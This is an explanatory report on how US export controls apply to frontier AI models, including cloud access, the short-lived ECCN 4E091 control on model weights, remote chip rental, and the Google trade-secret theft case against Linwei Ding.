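# What export law cannot reach: theft, API access and remote use of frontier AI models

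## What export controls cover, and four ways a model's abilities can leave the country

An export control is a law that requires government permission before certain goods, software or technology go to a foreign place or person. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR cover machine tools, lasers and encryption software, among other items. Since 2022 they have also restricted shipments to China of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence.

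Frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, do not fit this system well. A foreign government or company that wants such a model's abilities may obtain a copy, honestly or by theft. It may also use the model over the internet while the model stays in the United States, or rent chips in a third country to train its own. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), attributes part of the problem to the EAR's definition of an export, which predates the modern internet and suits physical shipments.

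### From item to license

BIS's *Part 732* starts from five facts about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The last can rule out a customer who finances or ships goods for a foreign weapons project, even if the sale is unrelated to that project.

The exporter first determines whether the item is "subject to the EAR." BIS's *Part 734* covers everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content (usually 25 percent by value, or 10 percent for the most restricted destinations), and some foreign goods made with US technology. It mostly excludes published information and software. An item subject to the EAR may still not need a license, and most of the exporter's remaining work is determining whether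 it does.

The exporter next classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and the reasons for controlling it. Gravity meters, for example, have the code 6A007 and are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter then checks those reasons against the destination in the Country Chart, where an X means the shipment needs a license. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99 and aren't checked against the chart. Exporters are responsible for these steps themselves. They can ask BIS for a classification, but a firm that gets the code wrong is still required to have a license if the correct code calls for one.

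The checks on user and use come next, and they apply to unlisted items too. An end-use control requires a license based on what an item will be used for or who will use it. An EAR99 product that could go to an ordinary buyer in some country without a license may need one if the buyer runs a missile program. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company for specific transactions by notifying it in an "is-informed" letter.

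BIS also restricts exports to particular users, whom it names on its *Entity List*. The list began in February 1997 with parties that might divert goods to programs for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing now include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides whom to add. An exporter needs a license to send a listed party any item specified in that party's entry, with almost no exceptions. To close a gap involving subsidiaries, BIS issued a rule in September 2025 that extended the limits to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) put that rule on hold through January 10, 2027.

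Many of the checks on use depend on what the exporter knows. BIS defines "knowledge" to include an awareness of a high probability that something is so, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a blog on corporate compliance, this is aimed at willful blindness. BIS advises firms to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances in a transaction that point to a forbidden use, user or destination. If a customer lies convincingly and raises no red flags, the seller lacks knowledge and so does not violate the rules that depend on it.

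A shipment that needs a license may still qualify for a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions attached. Exceptions seldom override the prohibitions on particular users and uses. If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a license. According to the National Law Review, a typical application contains the item's code and specifications, the recipients' names and ownership, a statement of how they will use the item, and supporting papers such as contracts.

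BIS's *Part 750* gives the agency nine days to approve a license application, give notice that it intends to deny it, return it or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation, and BIS treats silence as no objection. Disagreements go up through a series of committees and can reach the President. The whole process must finish within 90 days, although certain steps, including some checks on the foreign recipient, don't count toward that limit. An applicant facing denial gets the reasons in writing, as far as national security permits, and has 20 days to respond. BIS relies on what the applicant has told it when it grants a license, and a false statement makes the license void from the day of issue.

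The government therefore depends on the exporter at nearly every step. The exporter classifies the item, asks who the customer is, notices red flags and files the license application. This suggests that a license requirement directly constrains only those who would apply for one. It can deter anyone else only through the threat of later punishment, which is serious for a company with offices and customers in the United States but much less so for a foreign intelligence service. If this is right, the value of any control on AI depends on how much of the leakage goes through firms that would ask permission.

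### Export, reexport and release

The EAR's basic definition of an export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner, including by email. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change of user or use within a single foreign country.

Technology can also be transferred without crossing a border. Under the EAR, a release is an act that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, either by letting that person inspect it or through a spoken or written exchange. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected groups, such as refugees, are not foreign persons. A Chinese engineer in California on a temporary work visa is therefore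 a foreign person, while a colleague with a green card is not.

BIS has read "release" rather narrowly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a 2026 dispute over two AI models, cites a 2016 rule in which BIS distinguished revealing a technology from merely giving someone a brief look at an item or potential access to it. The deemed-export rule also covers only source code, which programmers write and read, and not object code, which a computer executes. Handing over a password or decryption key requires the same permission as handing over the technology it protects, if the person who does so knows that an unauthorized release will result.

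### What the user of a model receives

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture and code, and enough chips can keep running the model without the developer's help or consent, and can alter it by training it further. Harvard Law Review concludes that giving a foreign person access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology.

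Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The EAR generally excludes published technology and software, including these open-weight models. The strongest American models are mostly closed. BIS created a control-list entry for their weights, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025, but never enforced it and removed it in November 2026.

The public uses closed models as hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and answer over the internet. A person can type prompts into a chat page, and a program can send them through an application programming interface (API). The user receives an answer, such as text, computer code or an image, but the weights, architecture and source code stay with the provider. The provider can also record the exchange, refuse a request or close the account, none of which it can do to someone who has the weights.

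### Four routes out

The simplest route is a lawful transfer of the weights. A developer copies its model to a data center abroad to serve customers there, or lets a foreign employee work with the weights in an American office. The firm itself makes the transfer, the whole model crosses the border (or the law deems it to), and a compliance department can check whether the firm needs a license. However, sending unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if it has end-to-end encryption of an approved standard, nobody else receives the means to decrypt it, and the sender does not intentionally store it in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A firm could keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Europe under this exclusion, but the exclusion would no longer apply if the firm shared the key with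 a foreign partner.

Now that the 4E091 entry is gone, a careful exporter of model weights may find that it needs no license. Weights that no other entry describes are EAR99, so the exporter need only check for embargoes, forbidden users and forbidden uses. How well the control works on this route depends on what the rules require, even though the exporting firm is in a position to comply.

Theft also puts the same weights in foreign hands. The thief may be an employee who copies files to a private account or a state hacker working from outside, and the developer may not learn of the loss for months. Thieves don't apply for export licenses, but the EAR formally cover them, since an export includes taking an item out of the country "in any manner". BIS also requires authorization for any act that releases technology "to yourself or another person", with a stolen password or otherwise, but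 only to the extent that an ordinary export to the same person would need a license. If a lawful buyer could have received the weights without a license, the thief may not have violated the EAR, though the theft broke other laws.

The general definition of an export, which applies to technology, includes no duty to guard against theft, so a developer with poor security does not become an exporter when someone steals its technology. The rules for certain encryption software come closer to imposing such a duty. Making that software available over a network that people abroad can reach counts as an export unless the person offering it takes "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer".

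When a foreign customer uses a hosted model through its API, the provider takes part in every exchange and could, in principle, stop and apply for a license. A prompt crosses the border in one direction and an answer in the other. From 2014 BIS held that using software in the cloud without downloading it was not an export of that software, so providers had little reason to think they needed a license. The Commerce Department departed from this in June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its reply as a release.

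Even a willing provider may not know whom it is serving, because customers can give false names or buy access through intermediaries. A customer can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to transfer part of the hosted model's ability to a model it owns. The provider cannot control the new model, even though the original weights never leave the provider's computers.

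Chip rental does not require an American model. A Chinese company that cannot import a restricted chip can rent time on thousands of them in, for example, Malaysia. It sends its data and code to the data center, trains a model there and downloads the resulting weights, which it owns, while the chips stay in Malaysia. The seller complied with export rules by checking the destination and the buyer when it shipped the chips, and the data center's operator may be compliant too. For years, though, the operator seldom needed a license to rent out the chips. According to Latham & Watkins, countries barred from receiving the chips were "generally not prevented from remotely accessing" them in the United States or in countries to which the chips could be shipped freely.

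The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that BIS had not broadly regulated remote access, but warned in 2025 that providing chips for AI training could trigger the end-use controls if the work might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in a D:5 country or Macau. The scope of this exception was uncertain. A company renting out chips with only a vague idea of what its customer was training could easily fail to notice that the controls applied, or claim not to have noticed.

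In November 2026 the government moved to close the gap with a rule meant to stop anyone from getting around the limits on shipments through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19 and created an end-use control on advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. A company's nationality therefore matters even if it only rents computing power and never takes possession of a chip.

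## Why using a remote computer was not an export: the cloud opinions of 2009 to 2014

Before November 2026, the legal position on rented computers rested mostly on three advisory opinions, all of which favored the provider. An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS answers a question about how the EAR apply to particular facts. BIS publishes some of these letters, and its *Advisory Opinions* lists one from January 2009 on grid and cloud computing, one from January 2011 on cloud computing and deemed exports, and one from November 2014 on "cloud-based storefronts".

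### Computing power as a service

In its 2009 letter, BIS answered a company's questions about businesses that rent out computers over the internet for customers to store data or run programs. The company told BIS that customers had to download some software, which was generally open source, and that the provider could not see what customers were running. Its questions included whether the service was subject to the EAR, whether the provider became the exporter of a customer's results, and whether the provider had to ask about customers' nationality.

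BIS answered no to all three questions. Computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The regulations apply to items, and mostly to their movement. A customer who rents a computer sends in data and gets back results, while the computer stays where it is. *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (Villasenor 2011) contrasted this focus on movement with privacy and security, which concern access more.

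BIS also had to decide who exports the results. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States with the authority to decide whether an item is sent abroad and to control its sending. That authority belongs to a "principal party in interest", meaning a party that gets the primary benefit of the transaction. A customer who downloads its own results gets that benefit and is therefore the principal party. But BIS was considering a customer abroad, who could not be the exporter. Unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent, it was not the exporter either, so data could leave the United States without anyone counting as its exporter.

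The EAR still covered some of what a provider gave its customers. A provider that sent a customer non-public software for connecting to the service was exporting that software. Manuals, instructions and consulting were also subject to the EAR if they were not public and taught the customer how to use the computing capacity. A provider could therefore need a license to supply a manual even though it needed none to rent out a powerful computer.

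BIS also pointed to a weapons rule that covers services as well as items. Americans need a license for any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. However, a provider that could not see its customers' programs would seldom have known about such work. BIS added that serving some customers might separately require a license under Treasury Department sanctions.

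The EAR already restricted remote use in one case, which BIS addressed in answering another of the company's questions. License Exception APP, which covers exports of certain computers, barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using those computers "either physically or computationally". BIS said that this condition still applied to computers exported to a cloud provider, but not where a service drew on many machines at once and nobody could tell which one a customer was using. BIS reasoned that applying it there would have extended the restriction to machines that had never been exported under the exception. This reasoning seems weaker for a customer who rents an identifiable cluster of AI chips for months, though the condition never covered Chinese nationals.

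### Foreign staff and the customer's liability

The 2011 opinion addressed whether a cloud provider needed a deemed-export license for its own foreign-national employees. Suppose an American manufacturer stores controlled designs with an American cloud company, and one of the cloud company's network administrators is a foreign national who can see the designs. BIS said the cloud company did not need a license for that employee. It reasoned that the provider was not an "exporter" of the customer's data and so could not be making a deemed export.

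Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected to this step, arguing that someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter even without being an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is the point of the word "deemed". The objection seems right about the reasoning BIS gave. BIS might have had a better argument that the customer, who put the designs on the system, was the one releasing them.

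That argument would have been bad for customers. Villasenor noted that the administrator had received controlled technology, that BIS had cleared the provider, and that the administrator could hardly have exported to himself or herself. That left the customer as the only possible exporter. In theory the customer could have asked about the nationality of everyone on the provider's technical staff, but standard service agreements generally did not cover this.

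Customers faced a similar problem with the location of their data. In one of Villasenor's hypothetical cases, an American firm processes controlled data with a provider whose servers are all in the United States. The provider later opens a European facility and, without telling the firm, moves work there during peak hours in the United States. Violations may occur daily without anyone noticing. Schoorl (2012), in *Clicking the "Export" Button*, reports that a BIS official confirmed in 2010 that saving controlled data to a foreign server was an export. Civil fines could reach the greater of $250,000 or twice the transaction's value, and BIS could impose some of them without showing fault. Many lawyers told clients to keep controlled technology off the cloud.

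Under the early cloud rules, an American firm therefore faced strict requirements if its files ended up on a server in Europe, while a provider that rented American computers to foreigners faced very few.

### Using a program without receiving it

By 2014 companies were selling access to whole programs as well as to computing capacity. One asked BIS whether the 2009 reasoning applied to an online store whose customers could use all of a program's features in the cloud but never downloaded it. The company also asked whether foreign government users would need a license for certain encryption software, a category with special limits on exports to governments.

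BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) states that "there is no export of software" when a foreign user sends data to an American server and receives processed data back. Because the software stays on the server, BIS saw no basis for requiring a license, even for a government user. BIS also allowed the provider to export the encryption software to a non-government party in most countries to run the store from there. Government users who then worked with the software on that foreign server would not be receiving a reexport.

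Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gave the example of Adobe Photoshop, which a foreigner can use on an American server just as if it were on his own hard drive. But BIS considered only whether the user received a copy. This test followed the text and gave companies a rule they could apply. According to Latham & Watkins, it let the online software industry grow quickly without making each customer interaction a potential export.

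BIS said, however, that such a case might still involve an export of *technology*, even with no export of software. For instance, a program that returned the specifications of a controlled machine might be sending controlled technology to its user. BIS did not explain in the opinion how a provider should check for this.

The three letters were also narrow. Latham & Watkins point out that the letters depended on their specific facts, dealt mainly with providers, and were never meant to be a complete set of rules for the cloud. The 2009 letter said that different facts might bring different obligations.

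### The 2016 definitions

*Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a BIS rule that took effect on September 1 of that year, gave much of this thinking a firmer basis. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that the EAR "do not control services as such", apart from the weapons rule and a ban on servicing items involved in a violation. The State Department's regulations on military exports control some services directly. Congress and BIS could have chosen that approach for commercial computing too, but the EAR remained a system for controlling items.

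The rule also narrowed the meaning of "release". Schoorl explains that under the older approach, a foreign employee's ability to open a controlled file could count as a deemed export even if the employee never opened it. Under the new definition, an inspection counts only if it "reveals" the technology or source code. BIS reasoned that potential access is not a release because, by definition, it reveals nothing. Three commenters wanted BIS to add "actually" or a similar word, but BIS thought the text was already clear enough. So if a foreign network administrator has the password to a folder of controlled designs, no release occurs until he or she looks at them.

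This helps a provider of hosted software because a user who could extract the underlying technology but has not done so has not received it, and a user who runs the program normally may never see it. Commerce's June 2026 order against foreign access to two Anthropic models was hard to reconcile with both points.

The deemed-export rule covers "source code (but not object code)", so an American firm can let a foreign employee in Virginia run a controlled program in object form without a license. But sending software abroad is an export in either form, and BIS also treats both forms alike in its rule on handing over passwords.

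For customers worried about where their files were, the most useful change was the exclusion for encrypted transfers. It applies only if the customer encrypts the data before it crosses a national border. Some commenters wanted any "commercially reasonable" encryption to qualify, but BIS refused and required either the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or a method at least as effective. Commenters also pointed out that internet traffic may pass through servers in Russia or an embargoed country without the sender's knowledge. In response, BIS limited the condition on storage in those countries to intentional storage and clarified that data in transit is not "stored".

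The exclusion solves the problem of backups that move between countries, but it is probably less useful for ordinary cloud processing. A server usually has to decrypt data to work on it, and if the provider gets the key, the exclusion no longer applies. The exclusion is also unrelated to a foreign customer's use of an American chip, which BIS already regarded as a service.

In the 2016 rule, BIS also said that when someone breaks into a database of controlled technology, the hacker causes the release, not the "unwitting victim." The hacker can be liable without knowing that the files were controlled. The database's owner is liable only in cases such as conspiring with the hacker, or storing the technology there while knowing that the hacker would take it unlawfully.

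### A firm in Shanghai

These rules gave very different results for transactions that could serve the same purpose. Suppose that in 2025 a commercial firm in Shanghai wanted to train an AI model on advanced American chips.

If the company bought the chips, the seller needed a license to ship them to Shanghai or to a subsidiary elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement depended on where the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered, regardless of where the chips were going.

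If the firm rented the same chips in Virginia, the provider generally needed no license, because the chips stayed in the United States and the firm received computing capacity. Downloading the finished model to Shanghai sent it abroad, but under the 2009 opinion the provider was not the exporter of the customer's results. The main exceptions were weapons work and, after BIS's 2025 warning about AI training, military intelligence.

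Renting in Malaysia involved two transactions, the shipment of the chips to the data center and the operator's rental of them to the Shanghai firm. The shipment generally needed no license in practice if neither the operator nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, because BIS was not enforcing the broader country limits of its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. The rental generally needed no license either. If capacity is a service, the more natural reading is that the data center remains the user of the chips and its customer receives only the results, though one could argue that the rental gave the chips a new end user and so was a transfer within Malaysia under the EAR.

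If a firm in China downloaded controlled software from an American server, that was an export, and the sender needed a license if the software's classification required one for China. Since December 2024, a license key for the software has required the same authorization as the software itself. If the firm used the same program on the American server without downloading it, no software was exported under the 2014 opinion.

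### European and British wording

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation defines an export to include sending software or technology abroad electronically, and "making available in an electronic form" such software or technology to people outside the EU. Great Britain's version of the older 2009 EU regulation has similar wording. This appears broader than the American definition of release, since a company might make a controlled file available abroad before anyone opens it. But it still concerns software and technology, so it does not naturally cover renting a chip. Hosted software is a harder case because a foreign user can run the program, which is arguably enough to make it "available", but never receives a copy. It is unclear from the wording alone whether a European or British provider would need a license.

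## The only listed control on model weights: ECCN 4E091, 2025 to 2026

The Commerce Control List had no entry for the weights of an AI model until January 2025, when BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created ECCN 4E091. BIS issued the rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration, and most of it dealt with chips. It required a license to send weights covered by 4E091 to any country, and exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply.

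BIS chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, but producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of chips and several months. Someone with the weights can also more easily remove safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. BIS added that even one leak would make it difficult to stop copies from spreading.

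### Counting operations

ECCN 4E091 covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations", unless an exclusion applied. Parameters here means weights, the values a model learns in training. Operations are the calculations used in the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and prepare the data.

BIS included a worked example of how to count operations. A simple layer with N parameters needs 2N operations to process one piece of training data and another 4N to work out how to adjust the parameters, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. If the same formula holds for a whole model, a trillion-parameter model would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of data, since 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ is 1.02 × 10²⁶.

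BIS called computing power "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so a control on them would have been ineffective. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

BIS partly acknowledged a weakness in using computing power as a proxy for ability. It wrote that closed developers' private methods let them get more ability from the same computing power. A firm with very good methods could therefore train a stronger model below the threshold than a less efficient rival could above it. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

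Developers also train new models on text written by older ones, so BIS counted some of the computation behind that text. Otherwise, a firm could have spent 10²⁶ operations on a large model, used it to write training data for a small one, and exported the small one freely. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. A model distilled from a closed frontier model could therefore exceed the threshold even if its own training took little compute. However, an outsider who had copied a hosted model in this way would seldom know how many operations to add.

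### A threshold that rose with open models

The entry did not cover published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. An exporter had to know that number of operations to apply the exemption.

If a company had published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the effective threshold for closed models would have risen from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶, and it would not have come down as training methods improved. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert a closed model weaker than one anyone could download. An exporter could rely on any government guidance on the current threshold or ask BIS to classify its model.

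The publisher's nationality didn't matter, so a strong open release by a Chinese company could have narrowed the American control. The test was also cruder than its rationale, since it compared training operations rather than the models themselves. A closed model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a license even if it was worse than the open one.

Some companies train an open model further and keep the result private. The entry did not control these versions unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. In the example above, the limit would have been 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

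### Who could hold the weights

The rule listed 18 foreign destinations that BIS considered low-risk, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A license exception let developers send weights to companies located there if the company and any ultimate parent had their headquarters in the United States or a listed destination. Companies with headquarters in the United States or a listed destination could also hold weights in most other countries, but not in Macau or Country Group D:5. In those other countries, they had to store the weights in a facility that met specified standards of physical, computer and personnel security.

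An American cloud company could therefore have hosted a covered model in Brazil without a license, but a Brazilian company would have needed one to receive the same weights, whether in São Paulo or at a subsidiary in Paris. BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial.

The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed destination. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at an AI company headquartered in California could have worked with the weights without a license. This spared AI companies a lot of paperwork but left them to decide which foreign staff to trust.

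### Weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips

The EAR cover some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and BIS extended this principle to weights. If a data center outside the United States trained a covered model on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights were too, wherever they went. BIS treated the data center as a factory, the chips as a major component of it and the weights as its product. The weights remained subject to the EAR even after further training on other chips.

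Suppose a French company had trained a covered model in France on such chips. It could have sent the weights to a Japanese company under the license exception, but it would have needed permission from the US government to send them to an Indian one.

The rule also applied to a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia. Under the 2009 cloud opinion, the rental generally needed no license. BIS left that opinion in place and controlled the model weights the customer trained on the chips. Sending those weights from Malaysia to Shanghai would have been a reexport, which required a license that BIS would probably have refused. However, the control applied only to closed models above the threshold, and the Chinese customer was responsible for applying for the license.

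BIS also added a red flag for any cloud provider that helped to train a covered model for a company headquartered outside the United States and the 18 listed destinations. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

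### Hosted use and theft

Most of the control was aimed at lawful transfers of weights, though its provisions on foreign training also covered part of the chip-rental route. BIS deliberately excluded hosted models, writing that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on access through applications and APIs. It saw such access as a way for people abroad to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. The conditions for approved data centers in AGORA's copy also permit API access, and would ban it only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

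Theft was one of the main reasons for the control. BIS argued that sending advanced models to any foreign destination, even a close ally, increased the risk of theft or diversion. A license requirement could reduce the number of foreign sites holding a copy and impose conditions on the rest. It did much less to prevent theft from the developer's own computers, because a company that kept its weights in the United States needed no license and so had no new duty under 4E091 to protect them.

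ECCN 4E091 may have made some thefts easier to punish, because the EAR's rule on unauthorized releases depends on whether a lawful export to the same recipient would need a license. An export of covered weights to a Chinese buyer would have needed one, so a thief who released them to a Chinese company would have found it harder to argue that the EAR did not apply.

### Twenty-two months on the books

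Chip and AI executives opposed the rule before its publication, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that European Union officials feared losing access to chips. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive."

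4E091 remained in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release cannot remove a regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce disagreed, arguing that it had only begun rescinding the rule and told the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

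GAO seems right that telling officials not to enforce a rule was not provisional. A company that sent covered weights to Brazil without a license in late 2025 may have violated a regulation that the responsible agency had publicly promised not to enforce.

BIS formally removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted data centers serving Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the rule on foreign-made advanced chips.

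### What now governs closed weights

Unpublished weights that are in the United States or of US origin are still subject to the EAR, but because they have no entry of their own on the control list, they are generally EAR99 and usually need no license. On this reading, the list would not stop an American developer from selling its best model's weights to an ordinary commercial company in Shanghai. BIS could still block the sale with an is-informed letter if it learned of the plan in time.

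The provision on weights trained abroad depended on 4E091, so it no longer covers anything. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia may now face a restriction on the rental, but there is no longer a restriction specifically on the weights it takes back to China.

The EAR are less clear about access by foreign staff in the United States. BIS described AI models as "software programs" but put their weights in a technology category. The difference matters because the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Harvard Law Review's view that access to weights is probably a release of technology still seems better, but the entry that most directly supported it is gone. A lawyer could argue that weights are closer to object code because they are numbers that only a computer can use. As long as weights are EAR99, the question matters mainly for staff from embargoed countries.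 It would matter much more if BIS issued a letter covering a particular model.

Controls on hosted models are more sharply disputed. Harvard Law Review doubted the legal basis of the June 2026 order to Anthropic. Morrison Foerster also calls "contestable" BIS's assertion in the November rule about the legality of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access.

### Why published weights are outside the EAR

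The exclusion for open weights did not depend on 4E091 and has outlasted it. Under the EAR, technology and software are generally "published" once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and most published material is not subject to the regulations. This is a stronger exemption than EAR99 status. An exporter needs a license to send an EAR99 item to a foreign missile program, but an American developer can post its weights on a public website without one, even though the same program may download them.

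BIS also gave policy reasons in 2025 for excluding open models. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small research groups could use them to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the best translation applications on them. BIS said the government would continue to monitor the risks.

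BIS could try to narrow the exclusion, and its treatment of encryption software offers a precedent. The EAR treat encryption software differently from other software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". Much the same is arguably true of weights, which people download to run and hardly ever to read. But a license requirement would do little about copies already in circulation and would not stop foreign developers who trained their models without American technology from publishing them.

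Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints". One possible chokepoint is the private transfer of weights before release, which BIS can restrict because the weights are still subject to the EAR, though it probably could not use this power to prevent publication. The EAR's rule on services for certain foreign weapons programs could also cover an American who knowingly helps such a program adapt an open model. Hardware is probably the most practical point of control, since anyone who downloads a large open model still needs chips to run it and many more to train a successor.

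## Theft by an employee: the Google trade-secrets case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centers where the company trains its AI models. Beginning in May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year. The FBI called his conviction in January 2026 the first for AI-related economic espionage, though the judge later threw out the espionage counts. Prosecutors relied on trade-secret law and brought no charges under the EAR.

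### What Ding copied

According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen material covered the design of Google's Tensor Processing Units (its AI chips), its systems built on graphics processors, and a custom network card. It also covered the software that lets the chips communicate and combines thousands of them into one supercomputer.

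Prosecutors divided the trade secrets into seven categories, none of which was model weights. A rival with these files would have learned a lot about how Google builds a machine for training AI, but unlike someone who steals weights, it would still have needed to obtain chips, build the machine and train a model.

According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Ding pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's lower figure of more than 2,000 pages probably covers only the material that contained trade secrets.

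Meanwhile, emails from June 2022 indicated that he was becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, which Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names as Rongshu. He was in China from October 2022 to March 2023 and met investors there to raise money for the company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach computing capabilities "on par with the international level."

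Google did not notice the main series of uploads at the time. According to the March 2024 indictment, the company detected a further upload in December 2023 and questioned Ding, who said he had wanted a record of his own work. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Soon afterward, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, searched its network logs and found the earlier copying. FBI agents searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight and about 19 months after the first upload.

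### Two offenses and a question of timing

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes, both of which require a trade secret. Section 1839 of Title 18 of the US Code defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it.

Section 1832 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret intending to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intending or knowing that the theft will injure the owner. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison per count.

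The maximum penalty for economic espionage under Section 1831 is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The thief must intend or know that the offense will benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", meaning an organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs. The benefit need not be economic.

Ding first argued that section 1831 did not apply because no government had sponsored the theft and he had never disclosed the secrets. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both points. The statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and the benefit to a foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical. Chhabria let the charges proceed mainly because a company memo described marketing Zhisuan's services to public universities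 and city governments, although he called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself.

A jury convicted Ding on January 29, 2026 of seven counts under each section, one for each category of secret. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Chhabria acquitted him of the seven espionage counts on August 20 but upheld the theft counts.

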